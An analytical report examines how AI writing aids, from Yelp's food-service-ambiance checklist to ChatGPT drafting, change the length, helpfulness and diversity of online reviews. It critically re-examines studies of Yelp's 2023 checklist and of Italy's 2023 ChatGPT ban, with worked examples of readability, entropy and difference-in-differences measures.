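# How AI writing assistance affects the quality and diversity of online reviews and other user-written content

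## How AI enters a review, and how quality and variety are measured

Online reviews are short public descriptions of restaurants, hotels or products, written by customers for potential buyers. Buyers rely on them to choose, and a run of good or bad reviews can make or damage a business's reputation. Most reviewers are unpaid. Travellers submitted 31.1 million reviews to the travel site Tripadvisor in 2024, according to Tripadvisor (2025). Still, platforms often struggle both to get people to write reviews and to get reviews worth reading, as Wang, Liang and Wei (2025) note in *AI in the Pen*.

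AI writing assistance could help with both. The term covers any AI feature that helps a person write a text, from a reminder of what to mention to a complete draft, and people now use such features for petitions, forum posts and web pages as well as reviews. Assistance may make a single text better or worse. It may also make a collection of texts less varied, if different people's texts become more alike in wording, style or content, which researchers call homogenisation. Individual texts can improve even as the collection becomes less varied. For example, a thousand diners may each get a fuller review from the same tool, while someone who reads twenty of those reviews learns less than before because they all cover the same points.

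### From a checkmark to a full draft

The lightest form of help is the topic checklist, which recognises the topics a draft covers and ticks them off but writes no text. Yelp, an American site for reviews of local businesses, introduced one in April 2023. Its press release, carried by TMCnet (2023), describes three words at the top of the draft, "food", "service" and "ambiance", each of which turns green with a checkmark once the reviewer has addressed it. Reviewers can post without covering all three. Yelp added more topics in early 2024, and Localogy's *Yelp Releases a Barrage of AI-Powered Features* (2024) likened them to a template for people who find reviewing intimidating. Wang and colleagues found that, with the checklist, reviews grew longer and drew fewer helpfulness votes.

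In a chatbot interview, the customer answers the program's questions, and the answers become the review. Sachdeva, Kim and Dennis tested this in laboratory experiments in 2024. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, reviews given through a chatbot tended to be shorter and of lower quality, on a measure that combined the strength of the arguments with helpfulness votes. When the researchers gave the conversation more structure, the reviews got longer and the loss of quality shrank. This may be because chat invites short replies and people stop when the questions end. If so, the added structure worked like a checklist, and it could lead everyone to cover the same points.

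AI can also help people turn speech into a written review. Perera, Szabó and colleagues (2024), in *From Voice to Value*, built a phone application called Vocalizer for people who have just left a restaurant and don't want to type. They compared two versions in a one-month field study around several restaurants on a university campus. In the plain version, the user talked for up to five minutes, a speech recognition model transcribed the recording, and the user corrected the transcript by hand. The assisted version added GPT-4, a leading OpenAI language model at the time, which removed the "ums", repaired the grammar, cut digressions and rephrased sentences for clarity. The user saw the result next to the original transcript and could type instructions for further changes or press a button for tips.

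People mostly used the typed instructions to add information, clarify points and delete what they didn't need. They also became more confident that they could write a good review. That is encouraging for a platform short of contributors, but writers' confidence is weak evidence that readers are better off.

Perera and colleagues print an example of the automatic clean-up, in which a speaker rambles that the hamburger with wedges was "very good" but the chips maybe a bit too salty. In the cleaned version the meal is "quite enjoyable", the chips are "a tad too salty", and a new last sentence sums up "a good dining experience". The software was meant to keep the original content and tone. It kept the facts but arguably lost the tone, because the praise is cooler and the last sentence could close a review of almost any restaurant. The tips also steer reviewers toward particular topics. For a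 one-line review of a tasty soup, the sample tip suggests naming the soup and its ingredients, then saying something about the service or atmosphere, which are two of Yelp's three topics under slightly different names.

Vocalizer's clean-up is a form of rewriting, in which the model rewords a text the person supplies. Other tools suggest new phrases while the person is still composing. *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation* (Lehmann, Markert and colleagues, 2022) compared two such designs with 18 participants, who wrote birthday greetings and holiday texts on their phones. In one design, GPT-2, an early language model that is very weak by today's standards, offered three phrases of up to twelve words and the user picked one. In the other, it kept adding a word per second until the user stopped it to make corrections. Both designs led to longer texts than plain typing, and in both the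 participants felt that the machine had influenced their wording. Those who picked from a list still felt like the authors, but the continuous text weakened that feeling, even though it gave people more editing to do. The sample is tiny, and today's models would need far less correcting. However, Lehmann and colleagues also cite earlier work by Arnold and others in which phrase suggestions made writing shorter and more predictable.

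Drafting tools provide the most extensive help, producing a full text from a user's short description. For example, a customer might type "dinner for two, great pasta, slow waiter" into a chatbot and get back a tidy paragraph. Everything in the paragraph beyond those seven words comes from the model, which thousands of other customers also use.

### What the large platforms offer in 2026

Yelp's checklist was still the default for restaurant reviews when Wang and colleagues finished their draft in October 2025. But in February 2026 Yelp repeated that reviewers may not use third-party AI tools to write their reviews. It also reported that its systems had filtered out nearly half a million reviews with signs of AI text during 2025.

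Google uses AI to help people write some contributions to Google Maps, but not yet to draft reviews. Since April 2026, its Gemini models have suggested captions for the photos people add, which users can edit or remove (Reece, 2026, *3 updates that make contributing to Maps easier*). The feature started in English on iPhones in the United States. In August, *Ask Maps gets more helpful with food ordering and more* (Daniel, 2026) described a tool that lets people correct a listing or share a tip in conversation, for instance that there is more parking behind the building. *Google Tell Maps Is Live* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that when Claudia Tomina tested the tool soon afterwards, it prepared her tip for publication. When she asked it to leave a review, it gave her a link to write one herself.

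Amazon seems to use AI to help people read reviews but not to write them. Its instructions for leaving a review include choosing the stars, writing a headline and writing the text, but no AI step. This is weak evidence that no such feature exists, since a help page can omit one. For readers, AI summaries and the shopping assistant Rufus make it easier to get through reviews. Tripadvisor's group looks similar. The new features in Tripadvisor's *Building What's Next in Experiences* (2026) include review excerpts and AI-made tags such as "Great Guides" on its booking site Viator, which are also for people choosing what to book.

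Yelp's checklist is the only tool on these four platforms that clearly helps reviewers while they write, and it doesn't generate text. Reviewers who want a rewrite or a full draft mostly get it from a general chatbot in another window, so the platform receives only the finished text. Researchers know the month Yelp introduced its checklist, but they have to infer chatbot use from the text itself or from dates when access to chatbots changed.

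### Real customers and fabricated reviews

Public debate often confuses whether a customer had the experience with who worded the review. Tripadvisor's definition of a fake review, reprinted in NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024*, is based on knowingly biased or second-hand content and the aim of manipulating a property's reputation. It would cover a hotel owner who writes a fake review without AI, but not a guest who describes a bad night's sleep in broken English and has a chatbot fix the grammar.

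Becky Foley, who heads trust and safety at Tripadvisor, told the broadcaster CNBC that most AI-written reviews come from regular travellers who want more polished writing. That is the company's own judgement, and the text of a polished review doesn't show whether its author stayed at the hotel. Still, Tripadvisor lists the 214,000 AI-generated reviews it removed in 2024 separately from the 2.7 million it classed as fraudulent. Foley said the company removes AI-generated reviews to avoid a "sea of sameness". On this view, even an honest, well-written review can make the site as a whole worse if it sounds too much like the others.

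A rise in fabricated praise would also make reviews more alike, even if real customers' writing didn't change. Researchers who can't tell fake reviews from real ones may therefore attribute the effects of fraud to writing assistance.

### Measuring a single review

Length is the easiest thing to measure, but it is also easy to read too much into it. The cleaned version of the rambling hamburger transcript has 34 words instead of 41, yet it keeps every fact about the food. Informativeness is closer to what readers want, but researchers have no agreed way to measure it. They ask people to rate it or use stand-ins such as the number of aspects a review covers. In Amazon's advice to reviewers, saying that a coffee maker brews quickly but has a carafe that is hard to clean is more useful to a shopper than saying "Great product".

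Perera and colleagues collected the traits that earlier research associates with good reviews and gave them to the model behind Vocalizer's tips. The traits include specific detail, readability, and a tone so neutral that "I loved this product" counts as worse than a remark about durability. If quality partly means sounding neutral, a tool that raises quality for everyone will also reduce some of the differences between people's reviews.

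A readability index estimates how hard a text is to read from the length of its words and sentences. A common one is the Gunning Fog index, which Robert Gunning published in 1952:

Fog = 0.4 × (words ÷ sentences + 100 × long words ÷ words)

Long words are those of three or more syllables, excluding names, easy compounds and words that reach three syllables only through an ending such as "-ed". The result roughly corresponds to the years of schooling a reader needs. The cleaned hamburger review has 34 words, three sentences and five long words ("restaurant", "recently", "hamburger", "enjoyable", "experience"), which gives 0.4 × (11.3 + 14.7), or about 10.4. The raw transcript has only three long words, but its only full stop is at the end, so it counts as one sentence of 41 words and scores about 19. Split into three sentences, the same transcript would score about 8.4, which is easier than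 the cleaned version. Much of the apparent gain in readability came from punctuation, while the vocabulary got harder. This problem arises in practice because reviews typed on phones often lack full stops.

The usual measure of perceived quality is helpfulness votes, the clicks by which readers mark a review as helpful or useful. They are a poor measure because they also depend on a review's age and on how many people see it. Older reviews have had more time to collect votes. And if one reader in fifty clicks on any decent review, a review with 1,000 readers gets 20 votes while an equally good one with 200 readers gets 4. Amazon's "Top reviews" order adds to the problem by favoring reviews that others found helpful, which brings those reviews more readers. A careful study compares reviews of the same age and tries to allow for exposure, but outside researchers rarely know how many people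 saw each review.

### Breadth within a review and diversity across reviews

Topic entropy is a number that is low when a text keeps to one topic and high when it covers several equally. Researchers first run a topic model, software that groups words which tend to occur together and estimates what share of a text belongs to each group. Call the shares p. The entropy is then

H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over all the topics and ln is the natural logarithm. Take four topics, say food, service, ambiance and price. A review that gives 0.7 of its text to food and 0.1 to each of the others has an entropy of 0.250 + 3 × 0.230, or about 0.94. With equal shares of 0.25 the entropy reaches its maximum for four topics, ln 4, or about 1.386. A review about food alone scores zero.

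This measures breadth within a review, and a high value isn't necessarily good. Someone who wants to know about the noodles may prefer the review that scores zero. Wang and colleagues use textual entropy as a sign of complexity and reduced readability, so a similar measure can indicate either useful coverage or text that is harder to read.

Breadth within a review doesn't measure diversity across texts, which matters more for homogenisation. If a hundred reviews each give equal shares to the four topics, every review has maximum breadth, but the topic mix doesn't vary between them. If instead 25 reviews cover only food, 25 cover only service, and so on, each scores zero for breadth, but the collection is as varied in topic as four topics allow. The entropy of the pooled text is 1.386 in both cases, so it can't distinguish the two collections. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can, because it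 is the entropy of the pool minus the average entropy of the individual reviews.

| A hundred reviews | Average entropy of a review | Entropy of the pool | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every review covers four topics equally | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0 |
| Each gives 0.7 to one topic and 0.1 to the rest; 25 reviews favour each topic | 0.940 | 1.386 | 0.446 |
| Each keeps to one topic; 25 reviews per topic | 0 | 1.386 | 1.386 |

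A tool that nudges everyone from the bottom row towards the top makes each review more complete and the collection less varied, while the pool stays the same. Whether that is a loss depends on how many reviews people read. The top row is better for someone who opens a single review, but someone who reads thirty may get more depth from the specialists in the bottom row. Reviews with identical topic mixes can still disagree, since two diners can both spend a quarter of their text on the service and reach opposite verdicts.

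### Similarity, comparison groups and detectors

Researchers use embeddings to measure similarities that topic shares miss. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model uses to represent a text. Similar texts get similar lists. If each list is treated as an arrow, the cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and falls towards 0 as the angle widens. Mean pairwise similarity is the average cosine over all pairs of texts in a collection. For example, if the three pairs among three reviews have similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the mean is 0.6. If the mean rises to 0.8 after a new tool is introduced, the texts have become more similar.

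The score doesn't separate changes in wording, style and subject, because all three affect an embedding. "The service was slow" and "the service was quick" can have similar embeddings because they differ by only one word, despite their opposite meanings. Text length also affects the score, which complicates comparisons when the tool under study changes length. Because the score is an average, it may be the same for a collection that splits into two tight clusters as for one with no clusters.

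If reviews change after a tool's launch, that doesn't prove the tool caused the change. Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in a group that was not. If reviews on a site with a new tool go from 100 words to 110, and those on a similar site without it go from 100 to 106, the tool's estimated effect is four words, because the other six are attributed to causes that affected both sites. This estimate depends on the assumption that both sites would have changed equally without the tool. Researchers can check whether the sites followed the same trend before the launch, but not whether they would have continued to do so without the tool. Chatbots are harder to study this way than a feature on one site, because nearly everyone can use them, which leaves few people for the comparison group.

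Where nobody recorded who used AI, researchers turn to AI detectors, software that estimates whether a model wrote a text. Detectors miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text, and short texts give them little evidence. ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* cites research by Balázs Kovács of Yale which found that people can't tell AI-generated reviews from human ones, and that short texts may fool some detectors too. When AI text is rare, even a fairly good detector can flag more human reviews than AI ones. Suppose a model wrote 500 of 10,000 reviews, and the detector catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the human ones. It flags 450 AI reviews and 475 human reviews. Platforms can also use evidence beyond the text. Foley told CNBC that Tripadvisor's system depends less and less on what a review says and more on how it was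 posted. That helps against review farms but does little to detect a real guest who posts once, from home, after using a chatbot to polish the wording.

Detectors also complicate the study of homogenisation. Some work by picking out text that is typical of a model, so the reviews they flag resemble one another partly because of how they were selected.

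## Yelp's topic checklist for restaurant reviewers

Yelp's checklist, launched on 25 April 2023, ticks off "food", "service" and "ambiance" as a reviewer's draft covers them. Quartz called the feature generative AI at the time and reported that Yelp had trained its models on its own data and on third-party sources, but the tool doesn't write any of the review. It can still affect what people write about, how much they write and whether they post. Because the launch date is known, researchers can study the checklist without an AI detector.

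Yelp said the topics would help with writer's block and make reviews more helpful. They appeared first in the phone apps and were due on the desktop site that summer. Yelp's guidelines describe the best reviews as "personal, passionate" and rich in detail. A checklist doesn't quite encourage this, since someone who has written three enthusiastic paragraphs about a bowl of ramen still sees two topics without a checkmark.

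### Comparing 2023 with 2022

Wang and colleagues collected 1,559,528 reviews of roughly 45,000 restaurants in Atlanta, Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles, Minneapolis, New York and San Francisco. Yelp had given the checklist to all restaurant reviewers, so there was no control group among them in 2023. The researchers therefore used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in reviews after 25 April 2023 with the change after the same date in 2022, to remove ordinary seasonal swings such as busy summers. They also left out the holiday weeks at both ends of the year.

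Their main equation is

log Y = β₁ (Treat × Post) + β₂ Treat + γX + δ + λ + ε

Y is an outcome for one restaurant in one week, such as the average length of its reviews. Treat is 1 in 2023 and 0 in 2022, and Post is 1 for the weeks after 25 April in either year. X controls for the number and length of the restaurant's earlier reviews, δ for whatever is constant about the restaurant, and λ for the calendar week. ε is the error term. β₁ is the estimated effect of the checklist. Because the outcome is a logarithm, a β₁ of 0.048 means a rise of about 4.8 per cent.

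The study also compared the number of reviews and votes on Yelp with those on Google Maps, using the same restaurants during 2023. It didn't compare review length or topics across the two sites, because Google lets people leave a star rating without any text.

The table gives the main estimates in per cent. The last column covers anyone who had ever earned an Elite badge, which Yelp awards each year to people who write many good reviews. Brackets mark estimates that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

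| Change after the checklist (%) | All reviewers | Never Elite | Elite at some time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of reviews | +4.8 | +4.6 | +2.8 |
| Number of reviews | −2.5 | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| Helpfulness votes | −3.7 | −2.3 | −7.2 |
| Text about service | +5.5 | +7.4 | (+1.8) |
| Text about ambiance | +3.3 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| Text about food | +2.0 | (+0.4) | +2.4 |
| Topic entropy | +0.2 | (+0.1) | +0.3 |

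### Longer reviews, and fewer of them

The average review in the data has about 442 characters, so a rise of 4.8 per cent is about 21 characters, roughly the length of "Staff were nice too." Most reviewers may have ignored the checklist while a few added whole sentences. The study can't separate these two groups because it has no data on who saw the checklist or paid attention to it.

I'd be inclined to trust the direction of this result more than its size.

 

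The rise appears at every level of the analysis. It is 5.0 per cent when Wang and colleagues compare individual reviews, but 3.0 per cent when they follow the same reviewers over time, so part of it seems to come from a change in who was writing. Elite reviewers write longer reviews and reduced their reviewing less than others did, so their share of all reviews grew. This may be why the estimate for all reviewers is higher than the estimate for either elite or non-elite reviewers alone.

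The effect on the number of reviews is less clear, because the data seem to leave out weeks in which a restaurant got none. The smallest weekly count is one, and the main analysis has only 847,902 restaurant-weeks, whereas about 44,000 restaurants over 45 weeks in each of two years would give some 4 million. The 2.5 per cent estimate therefore applies only to weeks in which a restaurant got at least one review. It wouldn't change if a small café went from one review a week to one a fortnight.

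The choice of restaurants could also produce a fall. The sample includes only restaurants with at least one review in 2022. Some may have opened that summer, perhaps to a burst of early reviews, but none opened in 2023. This would make the later months of 2022 look busier than those of 2023 with or without a checklist. With Google as the comparison, the fall is 1.2 per cent.

Wang and colleagues see a trade-off between the length and number of reviews, because longer reviews take more effort. But four extra words don't seem like much of a deterrent. The checklist may instead have put off people who only wanted to leave one line, because two missing checkmarks made the line look unfinished. That would also raise the average length. If the missing 2.5 per cent of reviews had all been 50 characters long, their absence would raise the average by about 2.3 per cent, nearly half the measured effect,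 even if nobody wrote more.

### What the topic model counted

The topic model sorted the reviews' words into four groups, which GPT-4 labelled as service complaints, dining, cafés and desserts, and ambiance. The two food and drink groups were then merged. After the launch, the share of text about service rose by 0.6 per cent and the share about food fell by 0.5 per cent, while ambiance barely changed. These are relative changes. Service takes up about a quarter of the average review, so its share grew by about 0.15 percentage points.

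Most of the growth in the amount of text on all three topics, which looks more impressive, again comes from the increase in review length. The amount of text on a topic is each review's length multiplied by that topic's share of the review, so a review that gets 4.8 per cent longer with the same mix of topics gains 4.8 per cent on every topic.

The word groups also match Yelp's prompts only loosely. The twenty words most typical of "ambiance" include "great", "love", "recommend", "staff" and "friendly", but nothing about decor, music or noise. The service words include "wait", "minute", "ask" and "said", which fit complaints. A reviewer who answers the service prompt with "amazing, friendly staff" probably adds to the ambiance score. The model seems to have partly separated happy customers from unhappy ones.

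When Wang and colleagues follow the same reviewers over time, the shift towards service disappears, and the share of ambiance rises by 0.4 per cent instead. The checklist may well have broadened reviews a little, but these data are poor evidence about which topics gained share.

### Competence and autonomy

Wang and colleagues explain their results with self-determination theory, an account of motivation by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. It holds that people need to feel capable (competence) and to act according to their own preferences (autonomy). Reviewers can see from a checkmark that they are doing the job properly, which appeals to competence, but a fixed set of topics may limit their autonomy. Wang and colleagues predicted that reviews would become longer, broader and fewer if competence mattered more, and that nothing detectable would change if autonomy did. They conclude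 that competence mattered more.

In the researchers' explanation, newer reviewers follow the prompts because they have no settled style to keep. Elite reviewers want to meet expectations but also keep their own style, so they add the suggested topics to reviews that are already long. Readers then find these reviews overloaded, and judge them more harshly because they expect more from reviewers with an Elite badge.

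This is plausible, but the study didn't measure either need. A simpler explanation for the difference in length is that experienced reviewers forget less, so reminders help them less. The topic results also only partly fit the prediction. Reviewers without a badge added more text about service, but Elite reviewers added more than twice as much about ambiance, in percentage terms. An experiment could show some reviewers the three words without the checkmarks. If their reviews grew just as much, the increase would come mainly from the reminder rather than the sense of achievement.

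### Fewer votes, or fewer reviews to vote on?

The fall in helpfulness votes is surprising, since earlier research cited by Wang and colleagues found that readers consider detailed reviews more helpful. However, the votes appear to be weekly totals, because Wang and colleagues describe them as the number of votes for a restaurant in a week and list them among the quantities they aggregated. A restaurant with fewer reviews would then collect fewer votes even if readers found each review as helpful as before.

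Subtracting the change in reviews from the change in votes gives a rough figure for votes per review.

| Comparison (%) | Reviews | Votes | Votes per review, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviewers, 2023 against 2022 | −2.5 | −3.7 | −1.2 |
| Never Elite | −2.2 | −2.3 | −0.1 |
| Elite at some time | −0.8 | −7.2 | −6.4 |
| Yelp against Google | −1.2 | −6.1 | −4.9 |
| Same reviewers over time | −0.4 | −5.0 | −4.6 |

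Fewer reviews would account for about two thirds of the headline fall. The paper's analysis of individual reviews, which found a fall of 1.4 per cent, supports this reading. In the average week in the data, a restaurant got 1.66 reviews and 1.38 votes, or 0.83 votes per review. A 1.2 per cent drop in votes per review is one fewer vote for every hundred reviews.

The fall in votes nearly disappears among reviewers who never held an Elite badge. It is concentrated among Elite reviewers, and the reason is not fully clear. Their reviews attract larger audiences and so have more votes to lose, whereas a review that would have got no votes can't lose any. Elite reviewers may also explain the large drop when the same reviewers are compared across the two years, since people who post often enough to appear in both are more likely to have earned a badge. *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of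 User-Generated Content* (Knight, Bart and Yang, 2025) found the opposite pattern on Yelp for suspected AI text, with a penalty only for reviewers without a badge.

The age of the reviews also matters. Wang and colleagues began collecting data in March 2024, when a review from January 2023 was 14 months old and one from November 2023 was four months old. The comparison reviews from the same months of 2022 were 26 and 16 months old. If most votes arrive within the first year, the November 2023 review had a much larger share of its votes still to come than the January 2023 one. Votes would then seem to fall after April even if the checklist had no effect.

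Newer reviews had had less time to collect votes, so the votes were counted again in January 2025. The fall in votes shrank from 3.7 to 2.3 per cent, about the same as the fall in the number of reviews. The second count leaves out restaurants that had disappeared from Yelp, so the two figures aren't perfectly comparable, but they give little reason to think that the average review lost votes.

### Did the reviews become harder to read?

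Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of votes to greater complexity, which they measure with topic entropy. Average entropy rose by 0.2 per cent, from 0.745 to about 0.7465. If a review gives 70 per cent of its text to food and 10 per cent each to service and two other topics, moving about a thousandth of the text from food to service would raise its entropy by that much. In a review of average length, this is less than half a character.

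A small average effect can come from larger changes in a few reviews. If the checklist raised entropy by 10 per cent in one review out of fifty and didn't change the rest, the average increase would still be 0.2 per cent. But to lower votes per review by 1.2 per cent overall, those few reviews would have to lose 60 per cent of their votes, and it's hard to believe that a line about the decor could cause that. Two of the paper's robustness tables also print the entropy effect with a minus sign, probably by mistake.

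*Guiding without Generating*, the April 2026 revision of Wang, Liang and Wei (2025), also reports that helpfulness fell less when a review stayed focused on one dominant topic, which gives their explanation some support. But the checklist influences how focused a review is, and people who stay focused despite the prompts may differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups can't establish that losing focus reduced helpfulness votes.

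The readability results are weaker than the authors suggest. They report lower readability on all three of their measures:

- The Gunning Fog index fell by 0.8 per cent. A lower Fog score means easier text, as the authors' own table of definitions states, so this result points the other way.
- Lexical density, the proportion of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs among all words, fell by 0.4 per cent. The authors write in one place that dense text may be harder to process and in another that higher density means higher readability, so the fall could count as either.
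- The SMOG index, which estimates a school grade from the number of long words per sentence, rose by 3.9 per cent. This does point to harder text, but the authors note that the index is statistically invalid for texts of fewer than 30 sentences, and few restaurant reviews are anywhere near that long.

The SMOG formula shows why short texts are a problem:

SMOG = 3.1291 + 1.0430 × √(long words × 30 ÷ sentences)

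A review with five sentences and four long words scores 8.2. Adding "ambiance", a three-syllable word from Yelp's prompts, raises the score to 8.8, an increase of more than half a school grade.

A possibly bigger problem is that the lowest score in the data is zero, although the SMOG formula can't produce a score below 3.13. The software probably gave a zero to reviews that were too short to score. If so, a two-line review that gained another sentence could jump from zero to 7 or 8 without getting harder to read, and a tool would raise the average score just by lengthening reviews. Overall, the study provides little evidence that the checklist made reviews harder to read.

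### Other things that changed

Yelp announced the checklist alongside several other features that could affect votes. Reviewers could now add videos. Search results began to show relevant snippets from reviews, so people might open and vote on fewer reviews. Yelp also replaced the "Useful", "Funny" and "Cool" voting buttons with "Helpful", "Thanks", "Love this" and "Oh no", and reported a sixfold increase in reactions, according to Search Engine Land's *Yelp unveils 3 new features to transform user experience and boost engagement*.

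A reader who used to click "Useful" might now click "Thanks", which would lower the count of helpfulness votes even though the reader was just as grateful. Wang and colleagues don't discuss the new buttons. The switch may have been gradual, since Knight and colleagues still recorded "useful", "funny" and "cool" votes when they collected Yelp reviews in September 2023. Comparing Yelp with Google doesn't solve this problem, because it removes only influences that both sites share, such as a restaurant hiring a better chef, and the buttons changed only on Yelp.

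The comparison year, 2022, was also unusual. It began during the Omicron wave of Covid-19, so restaurant reviews may have picked up unusually fast that spring, and the method would record the lack of a similar recovery in 2023 as a fall. Yelp also said that contributions rose in 2022 because it had made reviewing easier. The analysis allowed for different trends in each city, but this doesn't remove a recovery that all seven cities shared. ChatGPT was available throughout the 2023 period, both before and after the checklist was introduced, but if more reviewers used it as the year went on, the study would attribute some of ChatGPT's effects on review length and topics to the checklist.

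The paper tests whether the two years were already diverging before the launch by estimating the difference between them week by week. Only six of the 70 estimates for the weeks before the launch were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce three or four. This is less reassuring than it sounds because all six concern the main results, which are review length, the number of reviews, and votes.

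Most of the lasting decline in votes came before the checklist existed. Relative to 2022, votes in the earliest weeks of 2023 were 2.5 per cent higher than in the last week before the launch. They dipped by around 3 per cent for some of the weeks after it, but from the eighth week on they were only 0.4 per cent below their level just before the launch, which is within the margin of error. The weekly figures are better evidence for an effect on review length. Length rose gradually after the launch, as one might expect if people got the checklist when they updated their apps. It was up by about 4 per cent in the sixth and seventh weeks and stayed close to that.

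Yelp reviews of other kinds of businesses may offer a better comparison group. The checklist at first covered only restaurants, food and nightlife, and Yelp didn't extend it to categories such as beauty, health and car repair until early 2024. Reviewers of hair salons in 2023 had the same voting buttons and the same access to ChatGPT, but no checklist. This comparison would have its own problems, since salons and restaurants have different seasons, but it would account for changes that affected all of Yelp.

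### Broader reviews and a less varied collection

The checklist gives every reviewer the same three prompts, so it could broaden each review while making reviews of the same restaurant more alike. At a ramen shop, people who would have written only about the broth may all mention the forty-minute queue and the noisy room as well. None of the prompts covers the price, the wheelchair ramp or the owner's stories.

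Some of this overlap is useful. From three opinions on the queue, a reader can tell whether a forty-minute wait was bad luck or normal, which isn't possible from one. The overlap is harmful if the added lines are perfunctory or replace details that only one diner noticed. The average amount of text about food rose after the launch, so there is no sign that the prompts reduced writing about food in general. Unusual details could still have disappeared, but a model with four broad topics wouldn't detect their loss.

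Wang and colleagues used entropy to measure the breadth of topics within each review, but they didn't measure whether reviews became more alike. Their averages allow a rough estimate for topics. Food and drink take up about 41 per cent of the average review, ambiance 35 per cent and service 25 per cent. Pooled text with those shares has an entropy of at least 1.08, against 0.745 for the average review. The gap of at least 0.33 reflects how much reviews differ in their topics. The checklist raised the average review's entropy by only about 0.0015, which would narrow the gap very slightly. It also moved text from food, the largest topic, to service, the smallest, which should have made the pool slightly more even and so widened the gap. Topic diversity across reviews can therefore hardly have fallen by more than about one per cent.

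That estimate doesn't cover wording. Thousands of reviewers may have satisfied the checklist with some version of "great service, nice ambiance", and topic shares would barely reflect the repetition. A more direct test would compare the mean pairwise similarity between reviews of the same restaurant before and after April 2023, using reviews of similar length.

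## Reviews before and after changes in access to ChatGPT

Access to ChatGPT has sometimes changed abruptly, so researchers can use the dates of those changes to study it, as with Yelp's checklist. Two studies have done this. The first uses a month when ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy, which mostly affected ordinary hotel guests. The second uses the days around OpenAI's price cuts and model releases to look for businesses that fake reviews.

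### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

According to Savat's *A cautionary tale* (2023), Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over concerns about consent and personal data. The ban lasted four weeks from 31 March 2023, and economists quickly saw it as a natural experiment. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that shares in Italian companies with more exposure to the technology fell by about 9 per cent relative to those with less.

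In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* (2025), Weilong Gu and Martin Spann of LMU Munich used difference-in-differences to compare Tripadvisor reviews of hotels in Italy, where ChatGPT was banned, with reviews of hotels in Germany and France, where it stayed available. The effect of having ChatGPT is the effect of the ban with the sign reversed.

The final version appeared in the *International Journal of Research in Marketing* in June 2026 and covers 117,816 reviews of 4,909 hotels. *AI-written reviews are more extreme* (2026), a summary of the article by the newsletter Science Says, reports that with ChatGPT available, there were 2 per cent more reviews and they were 9 per cent longer. Reviews with one or two stars were also more negative, and the content was more subjective.

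The summary gives no margins of error, but they can be estimated roughly. The method compares four review counts, for Italy with and without ChatGPT and for the other two countries in the same two periods. If the 117,816 reviews were split evenly, each count would be about 29,450. Chance variation alone would then give the estimate a standard error of √(4 ÷ 29,450), or 1.2 per cent, and a 95 per cent margin of about ±2.3 per cent. An uneven split would widen the margin. The 2 per cent rise in the number of reviews could therefore easily be due to chance, but the 9 per cent rise in length is much too large for that, unless lengths vary far more than usual.

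The 2025 version reported the rise in review numbers for reviews written on desktop devices. This makes sense because ChatGPT had no phone app until May 2023, and it's easier to copy text between windows on a computer. *Generative AI and User-Generated Content* (Knight and Bart, 2023), an early version of the Yelp study by Knight and colleagues, also linked AI use to more content per reviewer. But people who post a lot may be more likely to try new tools.

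### Could ChatGPT make the average review 9 per cent longer?

Only some reviewers used ChatGPT, so their reviews must have grown by much more than 9 per cent. If the other reviewers didn't change what they wrote, the rise in the average equals the share of reviewers who used ChatGPT multiplied by the extra length of their reviews. The last column of the table assumes that half the reviewers of Italian hotels lived abroad and never lost access.

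| Share of reviewers using ChatGPT | Extra length needed, all living in Italy | Extra length needed, half living abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 180% | 360% |
| 10% | 90% | 180% |
| 20% | 45% | 90% |
| 30% | 30% | 60% |

It's believable that a review would be 90 per cent longer when someone gives ChatGPT a few words and gets back a paragraph. It's harder to believe that one hotel guest in ten was doing this in spring 2023, some months after ChatGPT's launch. The AI-generated reviews that Tripadvisor removed in 2024 made up about 0.7 per cent of that year's submissions. The company surely missed many, especially those with only light polishing. But if only 0.7 per cent of reviewers used ChatGPT, their reviews would have to be about 14 times as long as they would have been without it.

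If the 9 per cent refers to average log length, a common measure in this kind of study, a tenth of reviewers would have to write reviews about 137 per cent longer. This figure is even higher because logarithms give less weight to very long texts.

The extra reviews can't explain much of the rise in average length either. If ChatGPT increased the number of reviews from 100 to 102 and the original 100 stayed the same length, the two new reviews would each have to be more than five times as long as a normal one to raise the average by 9 per cent.

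The table's last column matters because Gu and Spann's 2025 abstract describes the groups by the hotel's location, not by where the reviewer lives. A couple from Munich who reviewed their Rome hotel from home still had ChatGPT, while someone in Milan who reviewed a Paris hotel didn't. If the sample includes many such people, the effect on those who lost access must have been larger than 9 per cent.

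### Ways round the ban, and other events that month

Many Italians could also get round the ban, for instance with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-block entry points to an anonymity network, began to rise on the first working day after the ban and remained higher, while individual productivity recovered fairly quickly. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of software development, therefore also analyses the first week alone, when Italian users' productivity fell by 8.7 per cent.

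Workarounds make the measured effect smaller than the true one. If a third of Italian users kept their access, a measured effect of 9 per cent would correspond to a true effect of 13.5 per cent. This makes the result less plausible, even though researchers often find this kind of bias reassuring because it makes their estimates cautious. To produce the larger effect, a tenth of reviewers would need to write reviews 135 per cent longer.

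Hotel guests probably cared less about workarounds than programmers did. People who write fake reviews for money had more reason to use them, so the Italian result probably reflects honest customers' reviews more than fake ones.

The ban also affected only one country, so its estimated effect may include the effects of anything else that was unusual about Italy that April. Italy's public holiday on 25 April fell on a Tuesday in 2023, which made it easy to take a long weekend. In France, strikes against the government's pension reform disrupted travel in March and April. If guests in France wrote long complaints about their ruined trips, Italian reviews would look short by comparison even if Italians wrote as before. Adding more hotels doesn't help, because hotels in the same country share holidays and strikes.

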